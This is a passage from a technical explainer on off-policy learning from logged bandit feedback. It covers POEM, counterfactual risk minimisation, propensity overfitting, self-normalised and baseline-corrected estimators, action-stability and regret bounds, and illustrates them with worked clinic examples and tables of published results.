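The left side is the average reward under the candidate policy, and the right side can be estimated from the log. If rewards are never positive and are not shifted, the estimate becomes an upper bound on the policy's value, but a cautious learner needs a lower bound. Swaminathan and Joachims call the worst-case treatment of unseen actions very conservative. This treatment also creates the opposite incentive, to increase weight by matching the logged actions as often as possible, which becomes a problem in large policy classes.

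### The POEM algorithm

To test the principle, Swaminathan and Joachims built a learning algorithm called POEM, for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models. Its policies are *softmax* policies, which score every action and turn the scores into probabilities:

π_θ(a | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, a)) / Z(x)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of numbers describing the context and action together, θ is a list of adjustable weights of the same length, and Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying θ by a large number makes the policy nearly deterministic.

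An action can be a combination of many choices. In the experiments, the action is a set of labels for a document or image, so 22 labels give 2²² (about four million) possible actions. The sum Z(x) would take a lot of computation to evaluate directly, but if the score of a set is the sum of the scores of its labels, Z(x) splits into a product with one factor per label. The policy then reduces to a separate logistic regression for each label.

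POEM looks for the θ that maximises

ū − λ √( S² / n ), with uᵢ = rᵢ min( M, exp(θ · φ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / (pᵢ Z(xᵢ)) )

where pᵢ is the logged propensity, and ū and S² are the mean and sample variance of the uᵢ. The objective can have several local maxima, even without the penalty, so neither version of the algorithm is certain to find the best policy.

Large datasets call for stochastic gradient methods, which update θ after looking at a few rows. This works when the objective is a sum with one term per row, but the square root of a variance is not such a sum. POEM gets around this by *majorisation*, replacing the penalty with a simpler expression that is never smaller and that equals it at the current θ. Write s₀ and ū₀ for the current standard deviation and mean of the uᵢ. The square root is a concave function, so it lies below its tangent:

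S ≤ s₀/2 + S²/(2s₀)

The variance S² still contains −ū², which is not a sum over rows. That is concave too, so a second tangent gives −ū² ≤ ū₀² − 2ū₀ū. Putting the two together,

S ≤ A Σᵢ uᵢ + B Σᵢ uᵢ² + constant

A = −ū₀ / ((n − 1) s₀), B = 1 / (2(n − 1) s₀)

The right side has one term per row, as required. POEM computes A and B from the whole log, goes through the rows in small batches, and then recomputes A and B. Because the expression equals the true penalty at the starting point, any θ that improves the simplified objective also improves the real one.

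Differentiating the formula gives (uᵢ − ū₀) / ((n − 1)s₀), so the penalty pushes above-average weighted rewards down and the others up. When a row's weighted reward is more than about √n/λ standard deviations above the mean, the penalty outweighs the reward, and the learner makes the logged action less likely even though it turned out well. In the clinic, with 1,000 rows and λ = 11, that threshold is 2.9 standard deviations. Under "treat everyone", a treated mild patient who recovered has a weighted reward of 10, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean.

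*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that the variance penalty scales badly because computing it needs a pass over all the data. POEM makes this pass only once per round of updates, and each round already goes through every row.

### How well it worked

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four public datasets in which each item can have several correct labels. Scene has 6 possible labels and 1,211 training items, Yeast has 14 and 1,500, TMC has 22 and 21,519, and LYRL has 4 and 23,149. Because the correct labels were all known, they could simulate a log and then measure the learned policy's true performance.

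They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled items, then ran it over the training set four times, sampling a set of labels for each item from the policy's probabilities. The simulated log recorded the set, its propensity and the number of labels the policy got wrong, but not which ones. They held back a quarter of the log to choose λ. They repeated the procedure ten times, with a different 5% each time.

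The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item, so lower is better. "Batch" methods use the whole log for every update. The last row shows results for a model trained on all the correct labels, which are not available to methods that learn from the log.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| IPS, batch | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
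| POEM, batch | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| IPS, stochastic | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, stochastic | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM beat IPS in all eight comparisons, each time by a statistically significant margin, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. On TMC, with batch optimisation, the penalty reduced errors by about as much as IPS alone had. On LYRL, IPS reduced errors by 0.542 and the penalty by a further 0.003. Part of the advantage in the stochastic comparisons may be due to optimisation. Stochastic IPS hardly improved on the logging policy on Scene, but batch IPS, with the same objective, did nearly as well as POEM.

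On TMC, each validation run took 276 seconds with stochastic POEM, 950 with batch POEM and 49 with stochastic IPS. Swaminathan and Joachims found that the clipping threshold hardly mattered as long as it was reasonably large. On Yeast, POEM improved as they simulated more data from the same logging policy. They also made the logging policy for LYRL less and less random. POEM still found improvements while some randomness remained, but eventually it only matched a deterministic version of the logging policy.

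Xie, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* that POEM, like IPS, often still has a large mean squared error. They replace the recorded propensities with ones estimated from the log, and find that this gives a smaller error than ordinary IPS and consistently improves several existing methods.

There is less evidence from real logs. A system at the financial company Bloomberg picked an answer to a user's query, or none, and collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a pilot with about 4,000 training rows, POEM found a policy that improved ratings by over 30%, while IPS without the penalty found one that made them 3.5% worse. Both figures are IPS estimates from about 500 test rows, and nobody deployed the policies to check them. On the Criteo log, Lefortier and colleagues compared POEM and a doubly robust method with regression,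 and concluded that off-policy methods can outperform standard supervised learning on large real datasets.

### What λ leaves out

The capacity C cannot change the ranking of policies within one class, but it determines how large λ must be for the guarantee to hold. Maurer and Pontil's guarantee for the penalised learner likewise requires λ to grow with the square root of the log of the covering number. Choosing λ by validation does not tie it to the capacity of the class in this way.

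Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, argue that CRM's capacity term is impossible to compute even for simple policy classes, and that replacing it with a tuned constant loses the guarantee. The learned policy may then be worse than the logging policy, and they cite two papers in which policies learned with this kind of penalty failed to improve on the logging policy. They also call it inconsistent to choose λ by comparing IPS estimates on a smaller set of held-out rows, since the reason for using CRM is that IPS estimates are too noisy to trust.

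If the clinic searches downward from λ = 43 in powers of ten, as Swaminathan and Joachims do, it would try λ = 4.3, which favours "treat severe only", and λ = 0.43, which favours "treat everyone". If it holds back 250 of its 1,000 rows to decide between those two policies, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.14. The true difference is 0.05, so the clinic would choose the wrong policy more than a third of the time.

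### How the guarantee depends on the size of the class

An older and simpler bound makes the role of class size easier to see. Strehl and colleagues proved it for a learner that maximises the IPS estimate over a finite class of deterministic policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the propensities are known and none is below τ. Every weighted reward then lies between 0 and 1/τ. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

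(1/τ) √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true value. To cover all |Π| policies in the class, we allow each one a failure probability of only δ/|Π|, so that the total is still at most δ. This replaces log(2/δ) with log(2|Π|/δ). At worst, the learner has overestimated the policy it chose by this margin and underestimated the best policy by the same margin. Therefore

regret ≤ (2/τ) √( log(2|Π|/δ) / (2n) )

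For a class of a million policies, with τ = 0.1 as in the clinic and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log(40,000,000) ≈ 17.5. With 100,000 rows, the bound is 20 × √(17.5/200,000) ≈ 0.19. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1.4 million rows. A class of four policies would need about 400,000. The larger class has 250,000 times as many policies but needs less than four times as much data, because the bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

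The cost is very different if the class can fit every row separately. Suppose that each of the n rows has its own context, there are two actions, and the class contains a policy for every possible way of assigning actions to the rows. There are 2ⁿ such assignments. Strictly, a class that can do this for a log of any length is infinite, and the formula gives no finite bound at all. But even if we generously count only the 2ⁿ different behaviours on the log, the logarithm is n log 2 + log(2/δ). It grows in proportion to n, which cancels the n in the denominator. The bound approaches

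(2/τ) √( (log 2)/2 ) ≈ 1.18/τ

and more data does not reduce it. The table shows the bound on regret for the three classes.

| Rows in the log | 4 policies | 1,000,000 policies | Every assignment of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.87 | 11.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 11.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 11.8 |

Regret cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 11.8 is uninformative. Assigning treatment by coin toss would have been a better logging policy, with τ equal to 0.5, but the bound would still have been about 2.4, which is also above 1.

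The CRM bound is empty for this class too, although it takes variance into account. Its covering number uses lists of 2n entries, so it can reach 2²ⁿ, which makes C at least 2n log 2. The last term, 15MC/(n − 1), is then more than 20M however many decisions are logged. The estimate cannot exceed M, so the guaranteed value is always negative, even for a policy with no sample variance, because the last term does not depend on variance.

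This matters in practice because modern neural networks are often large enough to fit even random labels. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) calls a class *interpolating* if it can optimise the training objective separately at every row, and describes bounds based on class size as vacuous for such classes.

The actual regret may be far smaller than the bound, so an empty guarantee does not show that CRM fails. Similar bounds are empty for large neural networks in ordinary supervised learning, yet those networks often predict well on new data. Some later bounds replace the size of the class with a measure of how far the learned policy moves from a reference policy. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018) first did this for CRM, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues,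 2022) obtained informative guarantees for neural-network policies in this way. Showing that CRM fails in a rich class requires a separate argument about which policy it selects from that class.

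## Propensity overfitting in large policy classes

Swaminathan and Joachims, who introduced CRM, also found the first way in which a rich policy class defeats it. Their paper *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, published later in 2015, showed that a learner can raise its IPS estimate just by changing how often its policy agrees with the log, whether or not the logged actions worked well. They called this *propensity overfitting*. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which fits chance patterns in the rewards, it fits the random choices of the logging policy, so it can happen even if the rewards contain no noise and every propensity is correct.

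### Repeating the log

The paper's example has k contexts and k actions, both numbered from 1 to k. In context x, action x is right and earns 2, and every other action earns 1. (The paper uses losses of −2 and −1.) All contexts are equally likely, and the policy class contains every deterministic policy. The logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The best policy always picks the right action, so its value is 2.

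Take k = 100 and a log of ten rows. In about 63% of such logs, all ten contexts are different, and the class then contains a policy that repeats the logged action in every row. Each of its importance weights is 1/(1/100) = 100 and each reward is at least 1, so

V̂ = (1/10) Σᵢ 100 rᵢ ≥ 100

No policy can earn more than 2, and this one earns about 1.01 on average, the same as guessing, because the logged actions were guesses. The best policy's estimate counts only the rows where the logging policy happened to pick the right action. Nine times out of ten, none of the ten rows meets that condition, and the estimate is 0. The overfitted policy's estimate grows with k without limit, whereas an overfitted model in supervised learning can at worst appear perfect.

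More data helps only if contexts repeat, because a deterministic policy can match only one of the different actions logged for the same context. If the log has n rows but only l distinct contexts, some policy still has an estimate of at least kl/n. With 1,000 rows, nearly all 100 contexts will have appeared, so this bound is about 100 × 100/1,000 = 10, still five times the best possible value. If the clinic's records are so detailed that no two patients share a context, l always equals n and more rows do not help. A policy that repeats every logged decision then has an expected estimate of 1.25, which would mean a recovery rate of 125%.

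If we now subtract 2 from every reward, the right action earns 0 and the others earn −1. As in the clinic example in the previous section, a policy that avoids every logged action then gets an estimate of 0, which here is the true value of the best policy. About 90% of the policies in the class avoid every logged action, so most of them appear optimal, although a typical one earns about −0.99.

Swaminathan and Joachims conclude that this overfitting occurs however one transforms the rewards. The rescaling described in the previous section, which makes the worst reward 0, reduces it here. Wrong answers then add nothing to an estimate, so the best policy ties with the one that repeats the log. But the learner still has no reason to prefer the best policy, and if some actions earned an intermediate reward, it would again gain by repeating them.

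### The average weight as a warning

A simple check can reveal the problem. For any policy chosen before looking at the log, overlap implies that the expected importance weight is 1:

E[w] = E[ Σₐ π₀(a | X) × (π(a | X) / π₀(a | X)) ] = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) ] = 1

The average weight in the log, S = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ, should therefore be close to 1. In the example, it is 100 for the policy that repeats the logged actions and 0 for the policies that avoid them. For the clinic's policy of repeating every decision, it is about 2. In general, the expected average weight of a policy that repeats every logged action is the number of actions available.

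Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, bound how far S should stray. If no propensity is below p, then for one fixed policy

P( |S − 1| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²p²)

With the clinic's 1,000 rows and p = 0.1, the chance that S differs from 1 by 0.5 or more is at most 1.3%. This bound does not apply to a policy selected because of its estimate. A rich class will almost certainly contain some policies whose average weight is far from 1, and maximising the estimate tends to select them.

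Deciding when a departure is too large is harder. Lefortier and colleagues used the same check on the Criteo log, but *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) notes that there is no precise guideline for when to reject an estimate.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Swaminathan and Joachims put the same fact to work inside the estimator. Since E[w] = 1, the value of a policy can also be written as E[wr]/E[w]. Replacing both expectations with averages over the log gives the *self-normalised estimator*:

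V̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This is the self-normalised weighting mentioned earlier in connection with the effective sample size. The paper traces it to work by Trotter and Tukey in 1956. It is usually used to reduce variance. If a log happens to contain too many rows with large weights, the numerator and denominator are both too high, and much of the error cancels.

The estimator also removes both anomalies in the example. It is a weighted average of the logged rewards, in which row i has the share wᵢ/Σw. These shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the estimate can't leave the range of the logged rewards. If we add a constant c to every reward, then

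Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ + c) / Σᵢ wᵢ = V̂_SN(π) + c

so every policy's estimate moves by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

With 100 actions and 1,000 rows, the best policy matches the logged action in about ten rows, all with a reward of 2, so its estimate is exactly 2. The estimate for a policy that repeats an arbitrary logged action in each context drops from at least 10 to about 1.01. In the clinic, the estimate for repeating every decision drops from 1.25 to 1.25/2 = 0.625, below the 0.70 for "treat everyone".

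Dividing by the average weight introduces some bias, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In the extreme case of a log with a single row, the weight cancels and leaves just the logged reward. For a candidate that gives every action some probability, the estimator's average is then the value of the logging policy instead of the candidate's. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the log grows. By the law of large numbers, the average of wᵢrᵢ approaches V(π) and the average weight approaches 1, so their ratio approaches V(π), which means the estimator is consistent. But this argument applies to each policy separately, and it does not guarantee that the policy with the highest estimate in a very rich class is a good one.

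### Norm-POEM

Norm-POEM is POEM with the new estimator. It uses the same softmax policies and still subtracts a penalty for variance, now calculated with an approximate formula for the variance of a ratio:

Σᵢ wᵢ² (rᵢ − V̂_SN)² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)²

Swaminathan and Joachims tested it on the same four datasets as before, with logs simulated in the same way. To make the comparison fair, they optimised every method over the whole log at once. They ran each algorithm twice, once with rewards shifted to be positive and once to be negative, a change that should make no difference. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs.

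| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM, negative rewards | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| POEM, positive rewards | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Norm-POEM, negative rewards | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |
| Norm-POEM, positive rewards | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Normalised, no variance penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
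| Trained on correct labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

With negative rewards (positive losses in the paper), POEM got an average of 17.305 of the 22 labels wrong on TMC, while Norm-POEM got 2.079 wrong. Tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong on average. Norm-POEM's average weight was about 0.94, but POEM's was 0.000, which means its policy avoided the logged actions almost completely. As the previous section explained, the variance penalty does not steer training away from such a policy.

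With positive rewards, POEM erred in the opposite direction, with average weights from 1.23 to 5.35 on the four datasets. This hurt performance far less, and POEM still beat the logging policy on every dataset. On TMC, it was only slightly worse than Norm-POEM, despite an average weight of 2.80. An average weight far from 1 is therefore a sign that the estimate is wrong, but it doesn't measure how bad the policy is. Norm-POEM's average weights were all between 0.82 and 0.98, and it beat POEM by a statistically significant margin on every dataset.

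Not all of these policy classes were huge. TMC has 30,438 input features for 21,519 training items, so even a linear rule is very flexible, but Yeast has only 103 features for 1,500 items. Propensity overfitting can therefore occur in classes far too limited to fit every row.

The variance penalty still helped after normalisation. Without it, errors rose on all four datasets, and the increase was significant on all except Yeast. The increase was small on three of them, but on TMC the unpenalised version made 3.609 errors and was worse than the logging policy. Normalising corrects for the sum of the weights, but a few heavily weighted rows can still give a policy a high estimate.

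Norm-POEM was also faster, taking 228 seconds on TMC against POEM's 717, although each of its steps requires more computation. POEM's parameters kept growing as it pushed the probability of every logged action towards 1. Raising all those probabilities together does not improve Norm-POEM's objective, so it converged to smaller parameters in fewer steps.

### From a ratio to a subtracted constant

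Norm-POEM's ratio is poorly suited to training deep neural networks, which learn from small batches of rows. Like POEM's variance penalty, the ratio is not a sum with one term per row, because each row's effect depends on the denominator and therefore on every other row. Joachims and colleagues prove that no method that processes one row at a time can produce an unbiased gradient of the self-normalised estimate. The lack of such a sum also makes the estimator harder to analyse theoretically, so London and Sandler excluded it from their analysis.

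The 2018 paper found a way round this, called BanditNet. Suppose we knew the average weight S* of the policy with the highest self-normalised estimate. Among policies with exactly that average weight, the denominator is the same for all, so it is enough to maximise the numerator, which is the ordinary IPS estimate. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this constraint into an extra term with a multiplier c:

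(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ − c ( (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ − S* ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − c) + c S*

The last term is the same for every policy, so it drops out. The remaining objective is IPS with a constant c subtracted from each reward, which is again a sum over rows. Because S* is unknown in advance, BanditNet trains a network for each of several values of c and keeps the one with the highest self-normalised estimate. Raising c reduces the benefit of agreeing with the log and lowers the learned policy's average weight, so the search can move towards policies whose average weight is near 1.

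Joachims and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their hand-written logging policy mislabelled about 49% of the training images, and the log recorded only whether each guess was right. The error rate of the network trained on this log fell from 13% to 8.2% on new images as the log grew. With enough rows, it matched the same network trained on the correct labels. They used no variance penalty, because the dataset has no separate validation set for tuning one. They also proposed a numerical version of the earlier check. With 50,000 rows, the average weight had a standard error below 0.013, so they would discard as suspicious any solution whose average weight fell outside the range 0.974 to 1.026.

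With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, constants between 0 and 0.2 worked well. Joachims and colleagues report that plain IPS did worse than the logging policy, but they scored errors as losses, which is equivalent to rewards of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, plain IPS corresponds to c = 0, which is within the range that worked. The scale of the rewards therefore explains this failure, and the rescaling in the previous section would have avoided it. The test was also easy because one action earned 1 and all the others 0. As Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, subtracting any constant between those values makes the reward positive for the right action and negative for every other action. This is not true of rewards in general.

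### Choosing the constant

Later work has mostly asked which constant to subtract. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, add it back outside the sum:

V̂_c(π) = c + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − c)

Since the weights average 1 in expectation, this is unbiased for any constant fixed in advance. For a learner, it has the same gradient as BanditNet and as a doubly robust estimator whose reward model predicts c for everyone. Three methods with different motivations therefore come down to one choice. The constant that gives the most precise estimate of a policy's value is

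c* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

For "treat everyone" in the clinic, c* is about 0.90. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is then 0.025, compared with 0.065 for plain IPS and 0.028 for the self-normalised estimator.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, in large logs, subtracting the best constant, c*, gives a typical error no larger than self-normalising does. This is because self-normalising in large logs amounts to subtracting the policy's own value (0.70 in the clinic), which is rarely the best constant. Estimating c* from the same log reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, like the bias from self-normalising, but estimating it on separate rows avoids this. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a stable and convenient default for very small logs.

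The practical gain can be small. On logs from the shopping site ZOZOTOWN, Gupta and colleagues found an average relative error of 10.8% with the best constant, 11.1% with self-normalisation and 12.8% with plain IPS. The first two figures have standard deviations of almost 4 percentage points, so they are little evidence of a difference between the two methods. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) still uses self-normalisation in its main experiments because it substantially reduces the variance for long rankings, although the paper's theoretical guarantees do not cover the normalised version.

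The best constant to subtract when evaluating one policy need not be the best one for learning. When Joachims and colleagues subtracted the learned policy's own estimated value on CIFAR-10, that value was far outside the range that worked. For learning, Gupta and colleagues choose the constant that minimises the variance of the gradient. In simulated recommendation problems, this produced considerably better policies than BanditNet when training on small batches. They used linear models, however, so the experiment shows that this choice improved training but does not test it on a policy class that can fit every row.

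In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study the subtracted constant used when training language models on answers generated by a different policy. They prove that shifting this constant, combined with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, can make the learner more cautious where data are sparse.

### Policies that pass the check

An average weight of 1 does not rule out propensity overfitting, because excess weight in some contexts can offset missing weight in others. Suppose again that the clinic's records distinguish every patient, and that a policy repeats the logged decision for each mild patient and does the opposite for each severe one. The severe patients then have a weight of zero and the mild patients have an average weight of 2. Mild patients make up half of the log, so the overall average is exactly 1. Their weighted recovery rate is 0.85.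 Plain IPS and the self-normalised estimator therefore both estimate the policy's value at 0.85, which no policy for this clinic can reach. The policy's true value on the logged patients is 0.565.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, describe propensity overfitting as avoiding contexts with poor outcomes. A policy cannot choose which contexts arrive, so its average weight should be close to 1 within each context as well as overall. If every context is unique, enforcing this exactly would force the policy to copy the logged behaviour. They add that holding back validation data is generally not enough, because a policy that systematically avoids the sickest patients can look equally good on that data.

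Their remedy is to allow only actions that the log contains for similar patients. They tested it on a simulation of 30 months of brain tumour treatment, scoring policies from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy found by direct experimentation. A neural-network version of Norm-POEM averaged 77, and its validation estimates were 16 points too high. With the restriction, the average was 96 and the overestimate disappeared. There were only five runs, and the unrestricted results varied widely.

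Normalisation can also fail when a policy can choose actions outside the logged range. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) gives an example with continuous actions, where moving probability beyond that range shrinks the denominator and raises the estimate. Overlap fails there, so the expected weight is no longer 1.

Even with overlap, a sufficiently rich class can reach the highest possible self-normalised estimate without learning much. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove that a policy reaches this maximum if it gives some probability to the logged action in a single row with the top reward and none to the logged action in any row with a lower reward. In the clinic, a policy could choose the logged action for one patient who recovered and the other action for everyone who did not, and its estimated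 recovery rate would be 100%. Normalising the weights cannot prevent this, because each row still omits the outcome under the other action.

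## Why policies that can fit every row copy the logged actions

Self-normalisation and a subtracted constant adjust the log as a whole, but in an interpolating class the problem arises in individual rows. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that with such a class, randomness in the logging policy's choices causes errors in the learned policy. This can happen without large weights. If rewards are positive and the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, no weight can exceed 2, yet repeating the logged actions still maximises the IPS estimate.

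### Bandit error

A learner can also do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with missing rewards, such as having too few rows. To separate the causes, Brandfonbrener and colleagues imagine a second learner that sees the same contexts but receives the reward of every action in each row. Call its policy π_F, for full feedback, and the policy learned from the log π_B, for bandit feedback. Write π* for the best of all policies and π_Π for the best one in the class. Then the regret of π_B, measured against π*, has three parts:

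V(π*) − V(π_B) = [V(π*) − V(π_Π)] + [V(π_Π) − V(π_F)] + [V(π_F) − V(π_B)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from limiting the class. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite number of contexts with noisy rewards. The third is the *bandit error*, the cost of seeing only one reward per row. (The last two are averages over the logs that chance might have produced.)

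A very rich policy class has almost no approximation error, and large neural networks often have little estimation error either. How well they do on logged decisions therefore depends on the bandit error.

Unlike most error terms, this one can be negative. If a clinic's doctors nearly always choose well and recovery depends largely on luck, copying the doctors may work better than fitting a policy to the outcomes.

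### Action-stability

Suppose a logging policy chose between two actions by coin toss, and a second log has the same contexts but the opposite action in every row. The logs differ only in how the coin landed, so the best policy is the same for both. A good training objective should therefore have a single solution that is optimal on both logs. An objective is *action-stable* at a data point if the same prediction is optimal there whichever action was logged.

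Regression on the rewards passes this test, because a reward model that predicts the correct reward for every action has zero error whichever action was logged.

Weighted policy objectives usually fail it. At each row, their value has the form

f(a) × π(a | x)

where a is the logged action and f(a) is a coefficient that does not depend on the policy. For IPS the coefficient is r/π₀, and subtracting a baseline b makes it (r − b)/π₀. When f(a) is positive, the best choice for an interpolating class is π(a | x) = 1, and when it is negative, the best choice is 0. There are three cases:

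- If two actions have positive coefficients, the optimal policy would have to give each of them a probability of 1, which is impossible.
- If every coefficient is negative, the optimal policy would have to give every action a probability of 0, which is also impossible.
- If exactly one action has a positive coefficient, the policy that always picks this action is optimal whichever action was logged.

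The objective is therefore unstable unless exactly one action has a positive coefficient. (If a coefficient is exactly zero, every probability is equally good.) In the clinic, both actions have positive coefficients when a patient would have recovered with or without treatment. The log records a success either way, so an interpolating learner assigns probability one to whichever action the doctor chose.

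A baseline can stabilise the objective if, in every context, it is lower than the reward of the best action and higher than the reward of every other action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that finding such a baseline is generally as hard as learning the reward of every action.

### A worked example

The following example is not taken from any of the papers. There are two actions, and the logging policy picks each with probability 0.5. Every context is distinct, and the learner does not clip the weights. In half of the contexts, the better action earns 1.0 and the worse one 0.6. In the other half, the better action earns 0.4 and the worse one 0. Rewards contain no noise.

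The best policy has a value of (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70. It matches the logged action in half of the rows, each with a weight of 2, so its weighted reward is 2.0 in a quarter of the rows, 0.8 in another quarter and 0 in the rest. The mean of these weighted rewards is 0.70, which equals the policy's value. Their mean square is (4.00 + 0.64)/4 = 1.16, so their standard deviation is √(1.16 − 0.49) = 0.82.

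A policy that copies the log has a weight of 2 in every row. Its weighted rewards are 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0, each in a quarter of the rows. Their mean is 1.00 and their mean square is (4.00 + 1.44 + 0.64)/4 = 1.52, so the standard deviation is √(1.52 − 1.00) = 0.72.

The table compares four policies on the logged contexts, assuming that the log contains the four kinds of row in equal numbers.

| Policy | Value | IPS estimate | Standard deviation | Self-normalised estimate |
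|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the better action | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Copy every logged action | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Copy it unless it earned 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Copy it only if it earned 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Copying has a higher estimate and a lower standard deviation than the best policy, so CRM scores it higher at every penalty strength. The second and third policies tie because a row with no reward adds nothing to the estimate, whichever action the policy takes there. Lucky choices in those rows can raise the value of copying to at most 0.60.

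A larger penalty does not lead the learner to the best policy either. With 1,000 rows, copying maximises the CRM objective over the whole class for any λ up to about 23. Above that, the learner starts to lower the probability of the logged action in the rows that earned 1.0, because their weighted rewards are furthest above average. The logged action was the right one in those rows. No value of λ produces a policy worth more than 0.60.

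Self-normalisation chooses a different policy with the same ceiling. Its highest possible estimate is 1.00, which a policy reaches by giving weight only to rows that earned 1.0. This policy makes the right choice in all the high-paying contexts, since it switches away from the action that earned 0.6. But it also switches away from the action that earned 0.4, which was the better choice in its context. Adding a variance penalty changes nothing, because every weighted row has the same reward, so the estimated variance is zero. The average weight is 0.5, so the check from the previous section would at least flag the problem.

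Subtracting a constant has the same limitation, because no constant lies both between 0.6 and 1.0 and between 0 and 0.4. A baseline of 0.8 in the high-reward contexts and 0.2 in the others would solve the problem, but it requires knowing which contexts belong to each group and the rewards in each group.

### A lower bound on the logged contexts

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable on the logged contexts. Suppose there are two actions, every propensity is at least τ, and the policy class is interpolating. Write V_S for a policy's average expected reward on the contexts in the log, Δ(x) for the gap between the expected rewards of the two actions, and p_u(x) for the probability that the objective is unstable at x. Then, on average over logs,

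E[ V_S(π*) − V_S(π_B) ] ≥ τ E[ p_u(X) Δ(X) ]

The proof has three steps.

1. Because the class is interpolating, the learner's choice at a row depends only on that row's action, reward and propensity. It takes the logged action if the reward was positive and the other action if it was negative.
2. If the objective is unstable at the row, both rewards have the same sign. The learner's choice would then have been different if the other action had been logged, so one of the two possible log entries leads it to the worse action.
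3. The logging policy produces that entry with probability at least τ, and the mistake costs Δ(x). Averaging over the contexts gives the bound.

In the worked example, the objective is unstable in the high-reward contexts, where both actions give some reward, and stable in the others. The gap is 0.4 in every context and τ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, which equals the difference between 0.70 and 0.60.

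Since the bound is proportional to τ, it is largest when the logging policy is uniformly random. More randomness helps in a small policy class, because it keeps the weights small and the estimates precise, but in an interpolating class it makes more of the copied actions mistakes. A clinic that randomised its treatments to get a better log could end up with a worse learned policy.

### Unlimited data

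The bound covers only contexts that are already in the log. The second result of Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows that one simple learner, the nearest-neighbour rule, cannot do well on new contexts either. This rule treats each new context like the most similar one in the log.

Suppose contexts are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. In every context, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 1 + Δ, and the logging policy picks each with probability 1/2. With full feedback, every row shows that action 2 is better, so the nearest-neighbour rule always picks it and has no regret. Trained on the log with IPS, the rule copies the logged action of the nearest row, since all rewards are positive. Half of the time that is action 1, so the average regret is Δ/2. More data doesn't reduce this regret, because the nearest row gets closer but its action is still random.

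The policy class contains the best policy, and training with full feedback finds it, so the class is not the cause of the problem. A nearest-neighbour reward model would find it too.

The IPS objective also has the right target in expectation. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2025) derives the policy that maximises the expected IPS estimate. In each context, this policy picks the best action that the logging policy ever takes. The learner can reach that target if contexts repeat, because it then has to choose one action for several rows and picks the one with the larger total reward. In the high-paying contexts of the worked example, a learner that sees each context once picks the worse action half of the time. This falls to 17% of the time with ten rows per context and 0.6% with a hundred.

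### Experiments with neural networks

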